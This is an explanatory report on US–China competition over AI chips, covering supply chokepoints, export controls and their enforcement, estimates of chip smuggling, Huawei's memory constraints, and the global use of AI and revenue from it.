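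The United States would find Taiwan harder to replace than any other supplier, but Taiwan could not cut it off without serious harm to itself, because chips provide about a fifth of Taiwan's GDP and it relies on American support against China. Taiwan has restricted exports to weaker targets. In June 2025 it required licences for exports to Huawei and to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. That September it announced chip restrictions on South Africa in a dispute over its diplomatic office there, but suspended them within days.

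Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. The table shows their rounded shares of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, from Live Trading News' *The China Chip Shock* (2026). China was a major buyer until December 2024, when new American rules stopped the trade. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers that month alone. That is enough for about 875,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors, at eight stacks each, so the last shipments before the deadline considerably delayed the rules' effect on China's chip production.

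Refusing to sell to China now costs the three memory makers little because they are all effectively sold out. Epoch AI notes that customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. Cutting off American customers would cost South Korea more, since chips make up roughly half of its exports, according to The Straits Times' *Bank of Korea warns country's chip exports could fall*.

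The memory shortage seems to be hurting Huawei. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. The main uncertainty is CXMT, a Chinese memory maker. It has begun small-scale production of HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory, and plans to expand in 2027. Live Trading News reports that Alibaba's chip unit and the chip designer Cambricon have CXMT samples to test.

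### Materials and where factories make them

Japanese companies make most of the advanced photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that lithography machines print on. Tokyo used this leverage in July 2019, when it tightened export rules on photoresist and two other chemicals for South Korean chipmakers during a dispute over wartime labour. Japan never imposed a full embargo, and Korean factories kept running while Seoul funded domestic production and sought other suppliers. Tokyo lifted the restrictions in 2023, and South Korea still buys Japanese photoresist.

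A supplier's nationality can be a misleading guide to where its goods are made. American chipmakers buy about $27 billion of equipment and materials a year. Companies with headquarters in the United States, Europe and Japan supply 95 per cent of it, but those regions manufacture or assemble only 68 per cent, according to Semiconductor Industry Association figures reported in *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests* (Liang and Wang, 2026). More than 5 per cent originates in China, according to an article on the same Association report, *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). Even a small share can matter, because the lack of one inexpensive chemical can stop a factory.

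AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) concludes that self-sufficiency is unrealistic for the American chip industry. It recommends mineral reserves and second suppliers that factories have already tested and approved. In the formula above, reserves raise S and approved suppliers lower T. Both are much cheaper than making everything at home.

### How American law reaches a Korean factory

The most advanced lithography machines come from a Dutch company, most of the advanced photoresist comes from Japanese companies, and only one of the three big memory makers is American. The United States makes up for this with the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to some goods even if a foreign company makes them abroad and sells them to another foreign company.

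The rule applies to goods that meet two conditions. They must be the direct product of listed American technology or software, or come from a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product. They must also be going to a destination, company or use that the rule names. Nearly all advanced chips meet the first condition, because American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research supply almost every advanced chip factory. The American government decides which destinations, companies and uses the second condition covers. A Korean memory stack on its way to a Korean phone maker doesn't need an American licence, so Law in Action, a legal blog, goes too far when it writes that the United States can assert jurisdiction if its technology appears anywhere in the supply chain.

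In 2020, Washington applied the rule to Huawei, and TSMC stopped making the company's chips. In December 2024, Washington used it to stop Korean memory sales to China. A foreign factory that disobeys risks fines and the loss of the American tools and software it depends on, which is usually worse than losing a Chinese customer. However, the 2024 rules on chipmaking equipment exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which have their own controls. Washington preferred an agreement with the two governments to openly disputing jurisdiction, and their consent still matters a good deal.

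The rule also protects American companies from losing business to foreign rivals. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025) models a complete end to American chip sales to China without the rule. US companies lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year, while South Korean firms gain $21 billion, EU firms $15 billion, Taiwanese firms $14 billion and mainland Chinese firms only $9 billion. Because most of the business moves to other foreign suppliers, China loses much less than the United States gives up. Long opposes broad controls, and total decoupling is an extreme assumption, but the model shows why Washington wants its allies bound by the same limits.

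### Rare earths and the truce

China also has a chokepoint in rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Chip factories use them to polish wafers and to coat the inside of etching machines, and the precise motors in chipmaking tools contain rare-earth magnets. Many countries have the ores, but China does about 90 per cent of the refining. Its leverage extends beyond chips, and Rhodium Group argues that China's hold on magnets and batteries is a particular threat to robots and autonomous vehicles.

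China could withhold rare earths at unusually low cost to itself. It earns only a few billion dollars a year from exporting the metals and magnets, a small fraction of what it spends on foreign chipmaking equipment. New refineries outside China take years to build.

Beijing used this leverage twice in 2025. In April, after President Trump raised tariffs, it required export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them, and within weeks Ford had to close a plant in Chicago for lack of magnets. Washington responded in May by telling Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens to stop selling chip-design software to China, a measure that could have slowed Chinese chip design for years. It withdrew the order about six weeks later, in July, as part of a deal in which Beijing agreed to approve rare-earth exports.

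In October 2025, China added five more elements to its export controls and adopted a version of the American method. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the goods' value. Officials would review applications case by case if the materials were for making advanced chips. Such a low threshold would have been very difficult to enforce, since few manufacturers know where all the metal in their products comes from, but the threat could alarm foreign chipmakers even without perfect enforcement.

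Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce in South Korea on 30 October 2025. China suspended the October rules for a year but kept the April licensing system. The United States suspended its new "affiliates rule", which applied trade restrictions on listed companies to any firm they owned at least half of. In November 2026 the two governments extended the tariff truce to 10 January 2027, and Beijing extended its waivers for rare earths and other critical minerals, according to the column *AI bust hurts Chinese stocks far more than GDP* (2026).

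In the same month, Washington tightened its controls on AI chips, which the next section covers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, describes American policy as torn between bargaining with Beijing and enforcing the controls strictly, with a middle course more likely than either. Each government can still do serious harm to the other, and the truce only postpones the dispute.

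### Nexperia: one company, two governments

Nexperia makes cheap, simple chips for cars and electronics. It is based in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. In 2025 it sent about 70 per cent of its European-made chips to China for packaging.

On 30 September 2025, a day after Washington issued the affiliates rule, the Dutch government invoked a Cold War law that let it block decisions by Nexperia's management, saying it feared that the Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. An Amsterdam court suspended him a week later. On 4 October, China's commerce ministry banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Carmakers had little stock and no approved replacements, and Honda halted production in Mexico. China began exempting civilian orders in November, after the Trump–Xi truce. The Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November, but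 the dispute between the company's European and Chinese units continued.

The Dutch government had authority over Nexperia's headquarters and China over its packaging plants, and in the short run the plants mattered more. Replacing a packaging line and having carmakers approve its chips takes months, while a car factory without chips stops within days. *Chained to China* (2025), a report by the US congressional commission USCC, warns that Chinese overcapacity in such basic chips could drive other producers out of business. If so, cases like Nexperia will become more common. This threatens cars, weapons and data-centre power supplies more than the supply of AI processors.

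### Electricity

The United States and China each generate nearly all their own electricity, so neither can shut down the other's power stations by withholding exports. This makes electricity the one major input in which they can compete only by building more capacity.

In 2024, China generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity, compared with roughly 4,400 in the United States. It also added some 430 gigawatts of generating capacity, compared with about 50, though much of China's addition was solar and wind, which produce less electricity per gigawatt of capacity. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI chips needed 10 gigawatts of power. Running continuously for a year, they would use about 88 terawatt-hours, less than 1 per cent of Chinese generation. China could therefore power far more chips than it can get, while Rhodium Group considers energy the main constraint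 on new data centres outside China.

Spare power lets Chinese operators run less efficient processors, but it does not remove the need to manufacture them. The United States depends on foreign suppliers for transformers and other grid machinery, which also gives the supplying countries some leverage. Cutting off this equipment would delay new data centres but would not shut down existing ones.

### Who would lose most without Taiwan's chips?

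Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. It modeled a Taiwan shock and a decoupling by tracing chips through input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other.

The basic calculation goes back to the economist Wassily Leontief. Let A be a table of the inputs that each industry needs per dollar of output, f the goods that final customers buy, and x the total output needed. Since x has to cover both the inputs and the final goods,

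x = Ax + f, and so x = (I − A)⁻¹f,

where I is the identity matrix. Suppose a dollar's worth of car contains 2 cents of chips bought directly and 20 cents of electronics, and that chips make up a quarter of the value of the electronics. The car then depends on 2 + 5 = 7 cents of chips, though the carmaker's own purchases show only 2. Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos (2023), in *Hidden Exposure*, used this kind of calculation to show that American dependence on foreign suppliers, especially Chinese ones, is much larger than ordinary trade figures suggest, though still fairly modest for the economy as a whole. The results depend on how finely the tables divide industries. The OECD's *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain* uses new tables that separate chips from the rest of computers and electronics, which older tables lump together.

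China's greater exposure is plausible. Manufacturing makes up about a quarter of its economy and a tenth of America's, and Chinese factories put imported chips into much of the world's electronics. But 2.7 is a ratio of exposures, so we can't tell from it alone how many dollars either country would lose.

A standard input-output model tends to overstate the damage from a long shortage because it assumes that industries keep using inputs in the same proportions, have no stockpiles, and can't switch suppliers or outbid each other. Measuring chips by their value tends to understate the damage, since a lack of chips worth very little can hold up a far more valuable product. Dan Kim, the former CHIPS economist, recalls billion-dollar cruise ships that stood unfinished during the pandemic because they lacked $2,000 worth of chips. Rhodium Group, in its own work on a Taiwan conflict, adds that crucial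 data on chip supply chains aren't public and that trade models often omit the movement of people and ideas.

Estimates of the economic cost of a Taiwan war vary accordingly. Bloomberg Economics, in a report carried by Insurance Journal (2026), put the first-year cost of a US–China war over the island at $10.6 trillion, or 9.6 per cent of world GDP. China would lose 11 per cent of its GDP and the United States 6.6 per cent, a ratio of 1.7. That scenario covers far more than chips, so it can't be used to test Epoch's 2.7. A later Bloomberg study found the European Union more exposed than China, with a first-year loss of about $2 trillion, according to TechNews' *彭博：若爆台海戰爭將衝擊全球，歐盟首年經損 2 兆美元* (2026). Jacobs cites a 2022 Semiconductor Industry Association report that forecast an 11 per cent fall in American output from the loss of Taiwanese chips alone. The association represents companies that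 were seeking subsidies for American factories, and its estimate is the hardest to reconcile with the others.

None of these figures measures the loss to AI. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China and gets nearly all its new AI chips from Taiwan. If its stock would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold in a year, as recent chip sales imply, a year without deliveries would leave American developers with about 40 per cent of the compute they had expected. China would lose Taiwanese-made chips too, but its own factories could keep making small numbers of AI processors while they had memory, materials and spare parts. A Taiwan shock could therefore harm America's AI programme more than China's, even if it did more harm to China's economy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* also treats the island's supply chain as a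 condition of American leadership in AI.

China is the state most likely to cause such a shock, and it could do so with a blockade, without any legal authority over TSMC. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes an exercise with American officials and companies that found generally no good short-term responses to the disruption that would follow a Chinese attempt at unification. Capturing the factories would help Beijing much less than stopping them. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a restrained American foreign policy, argues that China couldn't restart production after an invasion because the United States and its allies would withhold vital inputs. The factories' Dutch machines, for example, would soon need Dutch engineers and spare parts.

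## Have export controls kept AI chips from China?

The controls have kept out most, but far from all, of the chips that Chinese companies would probably have bought. At the end of 2025, China had the equivalent of nearly 2 million H100 chips on its territory, roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute, and smugglers had probably brought in about a third of that. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which American rules generally allowed until November 2026. China's own chip output is growing, but a shortage of advanced memory limits Huawei, the largest Chinese producer, to a few per cent of what Nvidia makes.

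### The rules from 2022 to 2025

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the controls. Its first broad rule on AI chips, issued on 7 October 2022, was meant to slow China's military and surveillance programmes, according to Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China*. BIS scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its score is

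1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if its processing performance reached 4,800 and it also had fast links to other chips. Nvidia made versions of its best chips with slower links and kept selling to China. BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the test for links. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that BIS also added a limit on performance density, to stop buyers from getting the same power from a larger number of small chips. From then on, Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also needed a licence, wherever they were. In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls.

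The Biden administration's last rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), went much further by requiring licences for advanced chips worldwide. It was issued a week before the president left office. Eighteen close allies were largely exempt, while most other countries faced caps on the computing power they could import. The rule was meant to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and to keep the largest data centres under friendly control. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the Trump administration announced just before the deadline that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes that BIS didn't say what would replace it.

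For the next 18 months the official position was unclear. The older controls still applied, but some exporters may have thought they did not. Quartz (2026) reported that by May 2026 the question was whether Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places like Malaysia had been buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences. On 31 May, BIS stated in guidance that the 2023 requirement had never lapsed.

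### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the 2023 limits. Its peak speed is about 15 per cent of an H100's, but its memory is faster, so it is good for inference. China had imported almost $18 billion worth by April 2025, when Washington began requiring a licence for it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts these imports as 220,000 H100-equivalents. At 0.15 H100-equivalents per chip, that is about 1.5 million chips, a much larger purchase than the converted figure suggests.

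Washington lifted its block on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in July 2025. Beijing then restricted imports of the chip, within four months of the original US block, after its regulators had questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws that the company denied.

The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 and nearly seven times that of the H20. In December 2025 President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy it if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) followed on 15 January, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications. To collect the money, Washington put a 25 per cent tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way abroad, and Baker McKenzie interprets the easier licensing as tied to that route.

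Under the conditions published in the Federal Register, an exporter could send at most one H200 to China for every two it shipped for use in the United States. It also had to certify that the sales wouldn't delay orders from American customers or divert factory capacity from them. The Chinese buyer had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely.

Few licensed H200s seem to have arrived. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) describes the licensed shipments as limited. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) reports that in September 2026, eight months after the rule, the heads of Nvidia and AMD were still trying to regain access to the Chinese market, against entrenched opposition in both the US and China. The same article cites a forecast by the market research firm TrendForce that foreign suppliers'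 share of China's AI server market would fall from 34 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent in 2026. A large H200 trade would have raised that share.

American licence terms explain some of this, but Beijing's industrial policy probably matters as much. The government wants to build up the domestic suppliers Huawei and Cambricon, which lose potential sales when Chinese companies buy H200s. The H20 episode had already shown that Beijing would turn away American chips even when Washington was willing to allow their sale.

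### Four sources of compute

| Source | H100-equivalents | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.4 to 0.5 million | To end of 2025 | Remainder after subtracting Huawei's output |
| Smuggling | 0.66 million (0.29 to 1.6 million) | To end of 2025 | Indictments and press investigations |
| Domestic production | 0.71 million (Huawei only) | 2024 and 2025 | Model of chip production |
| Remote access | Perhaps a quarter of China's total | End of 2026 | Institute for Progress forecast |

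The first row, legal imports, is the least certain. Epoch AI says that the publicly alleged diversions, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal about a quarter of what China has imported legally or made itself. Legal imports and domestic production would then total 1.1 to 1.2 million. Subtracting Huawei's 0.71 million leaves 0.4 to 0.5 million legal imports, about half of them H20s. The true figure may be lower, because other Chinese designers also made chips.

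The sources also overlap. Epoch AI reports that a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Many of the "domestic" chips in the table therefore depended on foreign parts that Huawei had stockpiled or obtained despite the controls.

### Counting smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates the volume of smuggling in two ways, starting either from chips leaving legitimate supply chains or from chips on sale in China. Every smuggled chip should appear in both flows, so the two estimates should be similar.

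For the first, Epoch AI compiled public allegations from 2024 and 2025 covering about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted them for false or exaggerated reports and for chips that may never have reached China, then scaled up for cases nobody had detected. Suppose that half the alleged total, about 140,000 H100-equivalents, really arrived. If investigators find a quarter of the trade, the true volume is

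140,000 / 0.25 = 560,000.

The estimate is 1.4 million if they find a tenth and 175,000 if they find four-fifths. Epoch's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the unknown detection rate accounts for most of the spread. Epoch's central guess of 25 per cent for that rate draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not closely resemble chip smuggling.

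For the second estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells in a year. Reporters had found more than 70 distributors in one investigation and nearly 100 shops in another. Their sales vary widely, so Epoch used a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips a year per seller, and more while the H20 was banned. It then added about a fifth for buyers who don't use resellers. The median estimate was 700,000.

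Epoch combined the two estimates into its headline figure of 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This range is narrower than either estimate's own because averaging independent measurements partly cancels their errors. The true uncertainty is probably wider than Epoch's range, since the two estimates are not fully independent. Several cases appear in both, and the servers that the *Financial Times* found on sale in 2025 may include some from the largest American indictment.

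Two earlier estimates also suggest large-scale smuggling. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the 2024 total at about 140,000 chips, and ChinaTalk later estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. The three estimates are not independent, because ChinaTalk built on the think tank's numbers and Epoch borrowed part of its method. Still, the evidence supports the conclusion that smuggling was large by the end of 2025 and had grown. Epoch estimates that it roughly tripled, from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, as newer chips replaced older ones in the trade.

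### Megaspeed

Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the alleged diversions. In one, American prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company that passed them on to China. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million worth reached China.

The other is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia's inspections found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for, equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China, and Megaspeed denies diverting any.

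The American inquiry began in 2024. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on an internal no-sell list a month later, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. Commerce took no public action for another year and a half. In November 2026 the case became a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing calls the accusation groundless. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on the 23rd.

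Later that day Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba that had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian unit. Alibaba says Apex never diverted restricted chips and that it will contest the listing, according to bdnews24's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Supplying a listed company with anything covered by US export law requires a licence, which officials will normally refuse. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that the listing omits the footnote that would extend it to foreign-made goods, but BIS says exporting advanced AI chips to Megaspeed is now unlawful wherever they were made.

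Enforcement had been slow for political as well as legal reasons. The Commerce Department had added no one to the list since October 2025. According to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*, Reuters reported that the administration was holding off on listing more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek and the memory maker CXMT, to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Huawei's production increasingly depends on CXMT.

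### Rented chips and the November rule

A Chinese developer can use American chips without importing them by renting them in Johor, Malaysia. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to treat selling computing time as a service outside its rules, because nothing is shipped to the customer. It barred only certain customers and uses, such as work for military intelligence.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Rented capacity would have to rise from a third of China's domestic capacity to half of it during 2027. These are projections, but remote access may already supply about as much compute as smuggling does. A quarter of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk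 estimates China can use would be 700,000.

The US issued a rule against this trade in November 2026. Reports date the rule between the 15th and the 19th because BIS released the text several days before it became law. BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* gives 19 November as the publication date, and the rule took effect that day. The rule also formally repealed the AI diffusion rule.

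The licence threshold is 12 million on the BIS scale, equivalent to about 750 H100s. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, so without a licence Chinese customers can run modest workloads but can't train frontier models. According to National Law Review, the rule treats linked data centres as one and also covers access through an intermediary. The Vanguard USA lists an exception that lets operators serve the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

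A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS judged that these countries presented an unacceptable risk of diversion, and the Commerce Secretary can add others, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Chip factories now also need a licence to hand over advanced chips unless BIS accepts the company that designed them. This requirement may matter as much as the cloud provisions, because TSMC-made processors had ended up in Huawei's chips.

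The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. BIS had pressed Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate cloud services. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule seems to claim those powers without the act. BIS also announced, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. This suggests that BIS was reluctant to adopt the rule and may not enforce it strictly.

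It is too early to measure the rule's effect. Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve capacity abroad before it arrived, The Tech Portal reports, and operators with existing Chinese customers have until February 2027 to get licences. Nvidia had lobbied against the rule, saying it would backfire on the United States.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect, but the meeting didn't change it. China's account of the talks didn't mention chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The two leaders promised an action plan for "strategic stability" and more cooperation on AI, but gave no details on either. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures earlier in the week, but Beijing took none at the summit. Trump told Fox News that he might allow sales of Blackwell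 chips to China in two or three years, once better chips had replaced them. He had made H200 sales possible on similar terms.

### Why memory limits Huawei

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is far wider than the gap in numbers. Huawei's new Ascend 950 has about half the peak speed of an H100, a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. About 1.07 million of Huawei's chips will be 950s and the other 430,000 will be the older 910C, at nearly 0.8 H100-equivalents each:

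1.07 × 0.5 + 0.43 × 0.8 ≈ 0.88 million H100-equivalents.

Nvidia's output comes to about 23 million. Huawei's is just under 4 per cent of that, or 6 per cent at the top of Epoch's range.

Much of that output can't be repeated, because Huawei can make the 910Cs only with Samsung memory left over from before the December 2024 ban or smuggled in later. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower, Chinese-made memory that suits only the first stage of inference, when the model processes a user's request. Chinese factories will supply enough high-bandwidth memory for only 240,000 chips, according to Epoch AI.

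One can see what happens when Huawei relies on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone by multiplying two ratios, the amount of memory each company has and the computing power it gets from each gigabyte:

Huawei / Nvidia = (memory ratio) × (compute-per-gigabyte ratio)

2026: 1/73 × 1/3 ≈ 0.5%

2028: 1/11 × 1/9 ≈ 1%

China's memory supply rises from 1/73 of Nvidia's to 1/11 over those two years. But Nvidia also gets much more out of each gigabyte, which offsets most of the gain and leads to Epoch's figure of 1 per cent. If smugglers brought in ten times as much memory as China made in 2028, Huawei would reach about 11 per cent.

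The second ratio gets worse for Huawei because it can't use the best factories. Its manufacturer, SMIC, fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC can't easily fit many more. Huawei plans to make up for this by stacking layers of circuitry, but not before 2030, and Nvidia expects to do the same two years earlier on a better process.

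Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's when price is taken into account. Huawei's Ascend 950 with high-bandwidth memory probably costs around $20,000 and can read 4 terabytes of data a second, while Nvidia's B300 costs about $40,000 and can read 8. For work that depends on memory speed, as much of inference does, the two may offer the same value for money on paper, but Huawei's weaker software reduces its chip's value in practice.

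Some forecasts for China are much higher. Nick Brown's is that it could approach American levels of AI chipmaking within a decade if it keeps importing immersion machines. This is compatible with Epoch's forecast, which covers only Huawei and ends in 2030. TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80 per cent of China's AI server market in 2026, but both governments have shut most foreign chips out of that market, so the suppliers' share is a poor measure of how much computing power China gets.

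### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

The main objection to the controls is that they give Huawei a protected market. Chinese developers who can't buy Nvidia's chips have to get Huawei's chips to work, and their spending funds Huawei's next generation. DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Ascend 950s in 2027, according to Singh, though other large Chinese companies still rely heavily on Nvidia's software. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Korea Times that the biggest change since 2022 was "China's growing confidence in its chip self-reliance efforts". Jensen Huang has long argued that the United States would gain from selling China more chips.

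The controls have cost American companies sales. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November 2023 that China and a few smaller restricted markets had usually brought in 20 to 25 per cent of data-centre revenue. A fifth of Nvidia's expected output for 2026 would be 4.6 million H100-equivalents, which is a rough measure of both the sales at stake and the compute that the controls deny China. It is more than five times what Huawei will make in the year.

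Supporters of the controls reply that Huawei can't get enough memory for the chips it already wants to make, so more demand would not raise its output in the next few years. But selling Nvidia chips to China would add compute at once. A million H200s would exceed Huawei's entire production for 2026. The controls also did not create Beijing's ambition. China adopted a national plan in 2014 to lead the world in every part of the chip business by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*.

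The reply is the stronger argument for the period to about 2028, but it rests more on the controls on memory and chipmaking machines than on those on finished chips. A government could in principle sell China the chips and still withhold the machines. Whether those sales would slow Huawei depends on Beijing, which decides what Chinese companies may buy. When Washington allowed sales of the H20 to resume, Beijing kept the chip out, so it is doubtful that American sales could have held China's chip industry back for long.

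The objection is stronger over a longer period. Demand can't increase the supply of memory this year, but it can fund factories that will make it in 2029, and Chinese investors have more reason to build them while foreign supply is banned. Epoch expects Huawei's main constraint to begin shifting from memory to the chips themselves by 2028. We don't know how much of that progress would have happened anyway, because China was subsidising its chipmakers before the controls began.

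## Who uses advanced AI, and who earns from it?

People in many countries use AI built elsewhere, but most of the income goes to American companies. The United States hosts about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute, yet it ranks 21st by the share of working-age people who use AI. Two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, earn about ten times as much from AI as China's six leading firms combined. Developers around the world use Chinese open-weight models heavily, but Chinese companies earn very little from them.

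### Counting users and counting conversations

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. It starts from anonymised data on what people do on its own platforms, then adjusts for how many people have a suitable device (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Diffusion*). Suppose 40 per cent of the computer users Microsoft observes in a country use AI, and half of working-age people have a computer. The estimate starts at 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 per cent, and Microsoft scales it up to allow for phones.

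| Economy | Share of people aged 15–64 using AI, April–June 2026 |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 64.3% |
| Ireland | 49.9% |
| France | 49.6% |
| South Korea | 40.6% |
| United States | 33.0% |
| Germany | 32.3% |
| Japan | 24.7% |
| World | 18.8% |

Global AI adoption rose by one percentage point in a quarter, according to Goron's *Ireland rises to third globally for AI adoption*. Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* reports average adoption of 28.8 per cent in the Global North and 16.2 per cent in the Global South, and 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) reports that this gap widened. Japan, which started at 22.5 per cent, had the largest proportional gain.

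Microsoft has the least data on AI use in places where people use little of its software. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that countries with too little data get their region's average, so several countries in Sub-Saharan Africa have identical values. Data is also limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

Microsoft's estimate of AI use in China, about 16 per cent in the second half of 2025, is probably much too low. According to 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, the analytics firm QuestMobile counts about 380 million monthly users of Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot. China has roughly 965 million people aged 15 to 64, so Doubao alone would reach 39 per cent of them if all its users were that age. Some users are older or younger, some people are probably counted twice, and the app has grown since 2025, but these factors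 are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Anthropic's Economic Index counts conversations with its model Claude instead of people. The United States, India, Japan, Britain and South Korea have the most, Anthropic reports. India accounted for 5.8 per cent of Claude use in a sample of about a million conversations from November 2025. To compare countries of different sizes, Anthropic (2025) divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of working-age people. India has about 18 per cent of the world's working-age people, so its score is roughly

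5.8 / 18 ≈ 0.3,

or a third of what its population alone would predict.

The Economic Index doesn't cover use of ChatGPT, Gemini or Doubao, and it has no useful data on China or Russia, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Its ranking also reflects Claude's popularity with programmers, which probably raises the rank of India, the largest exporter of IT services. But Microsoft's and Anthropic's data have different gaps and both show that people in richer countries use AI more, so that finding is more reliable than any single country's rank.

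### Ten dollars to one

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026) puts the six firms' total at $11 billion and OpenAI's and Anthropic's at $105 billion. These are annualised figures, usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Anthropic had about $65 billion and OpenAI $40 billion. ByteDance led the Chinese firms with $4 billion, followed by Alibaba with $2.4 billion and Zhipu with $1.8 billion. Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax each had about $1 billion or less.

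Rhodium Group reached almost the same total, $10.7 billion, for seven Chinese firms. The agreement is only limited confirmation, since both estimates rely on company disclosures and press reports. They differ by a factor of two for DeepSeek, which publishes little. Rhodium's figure for DeepSeek is $500 million, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026).

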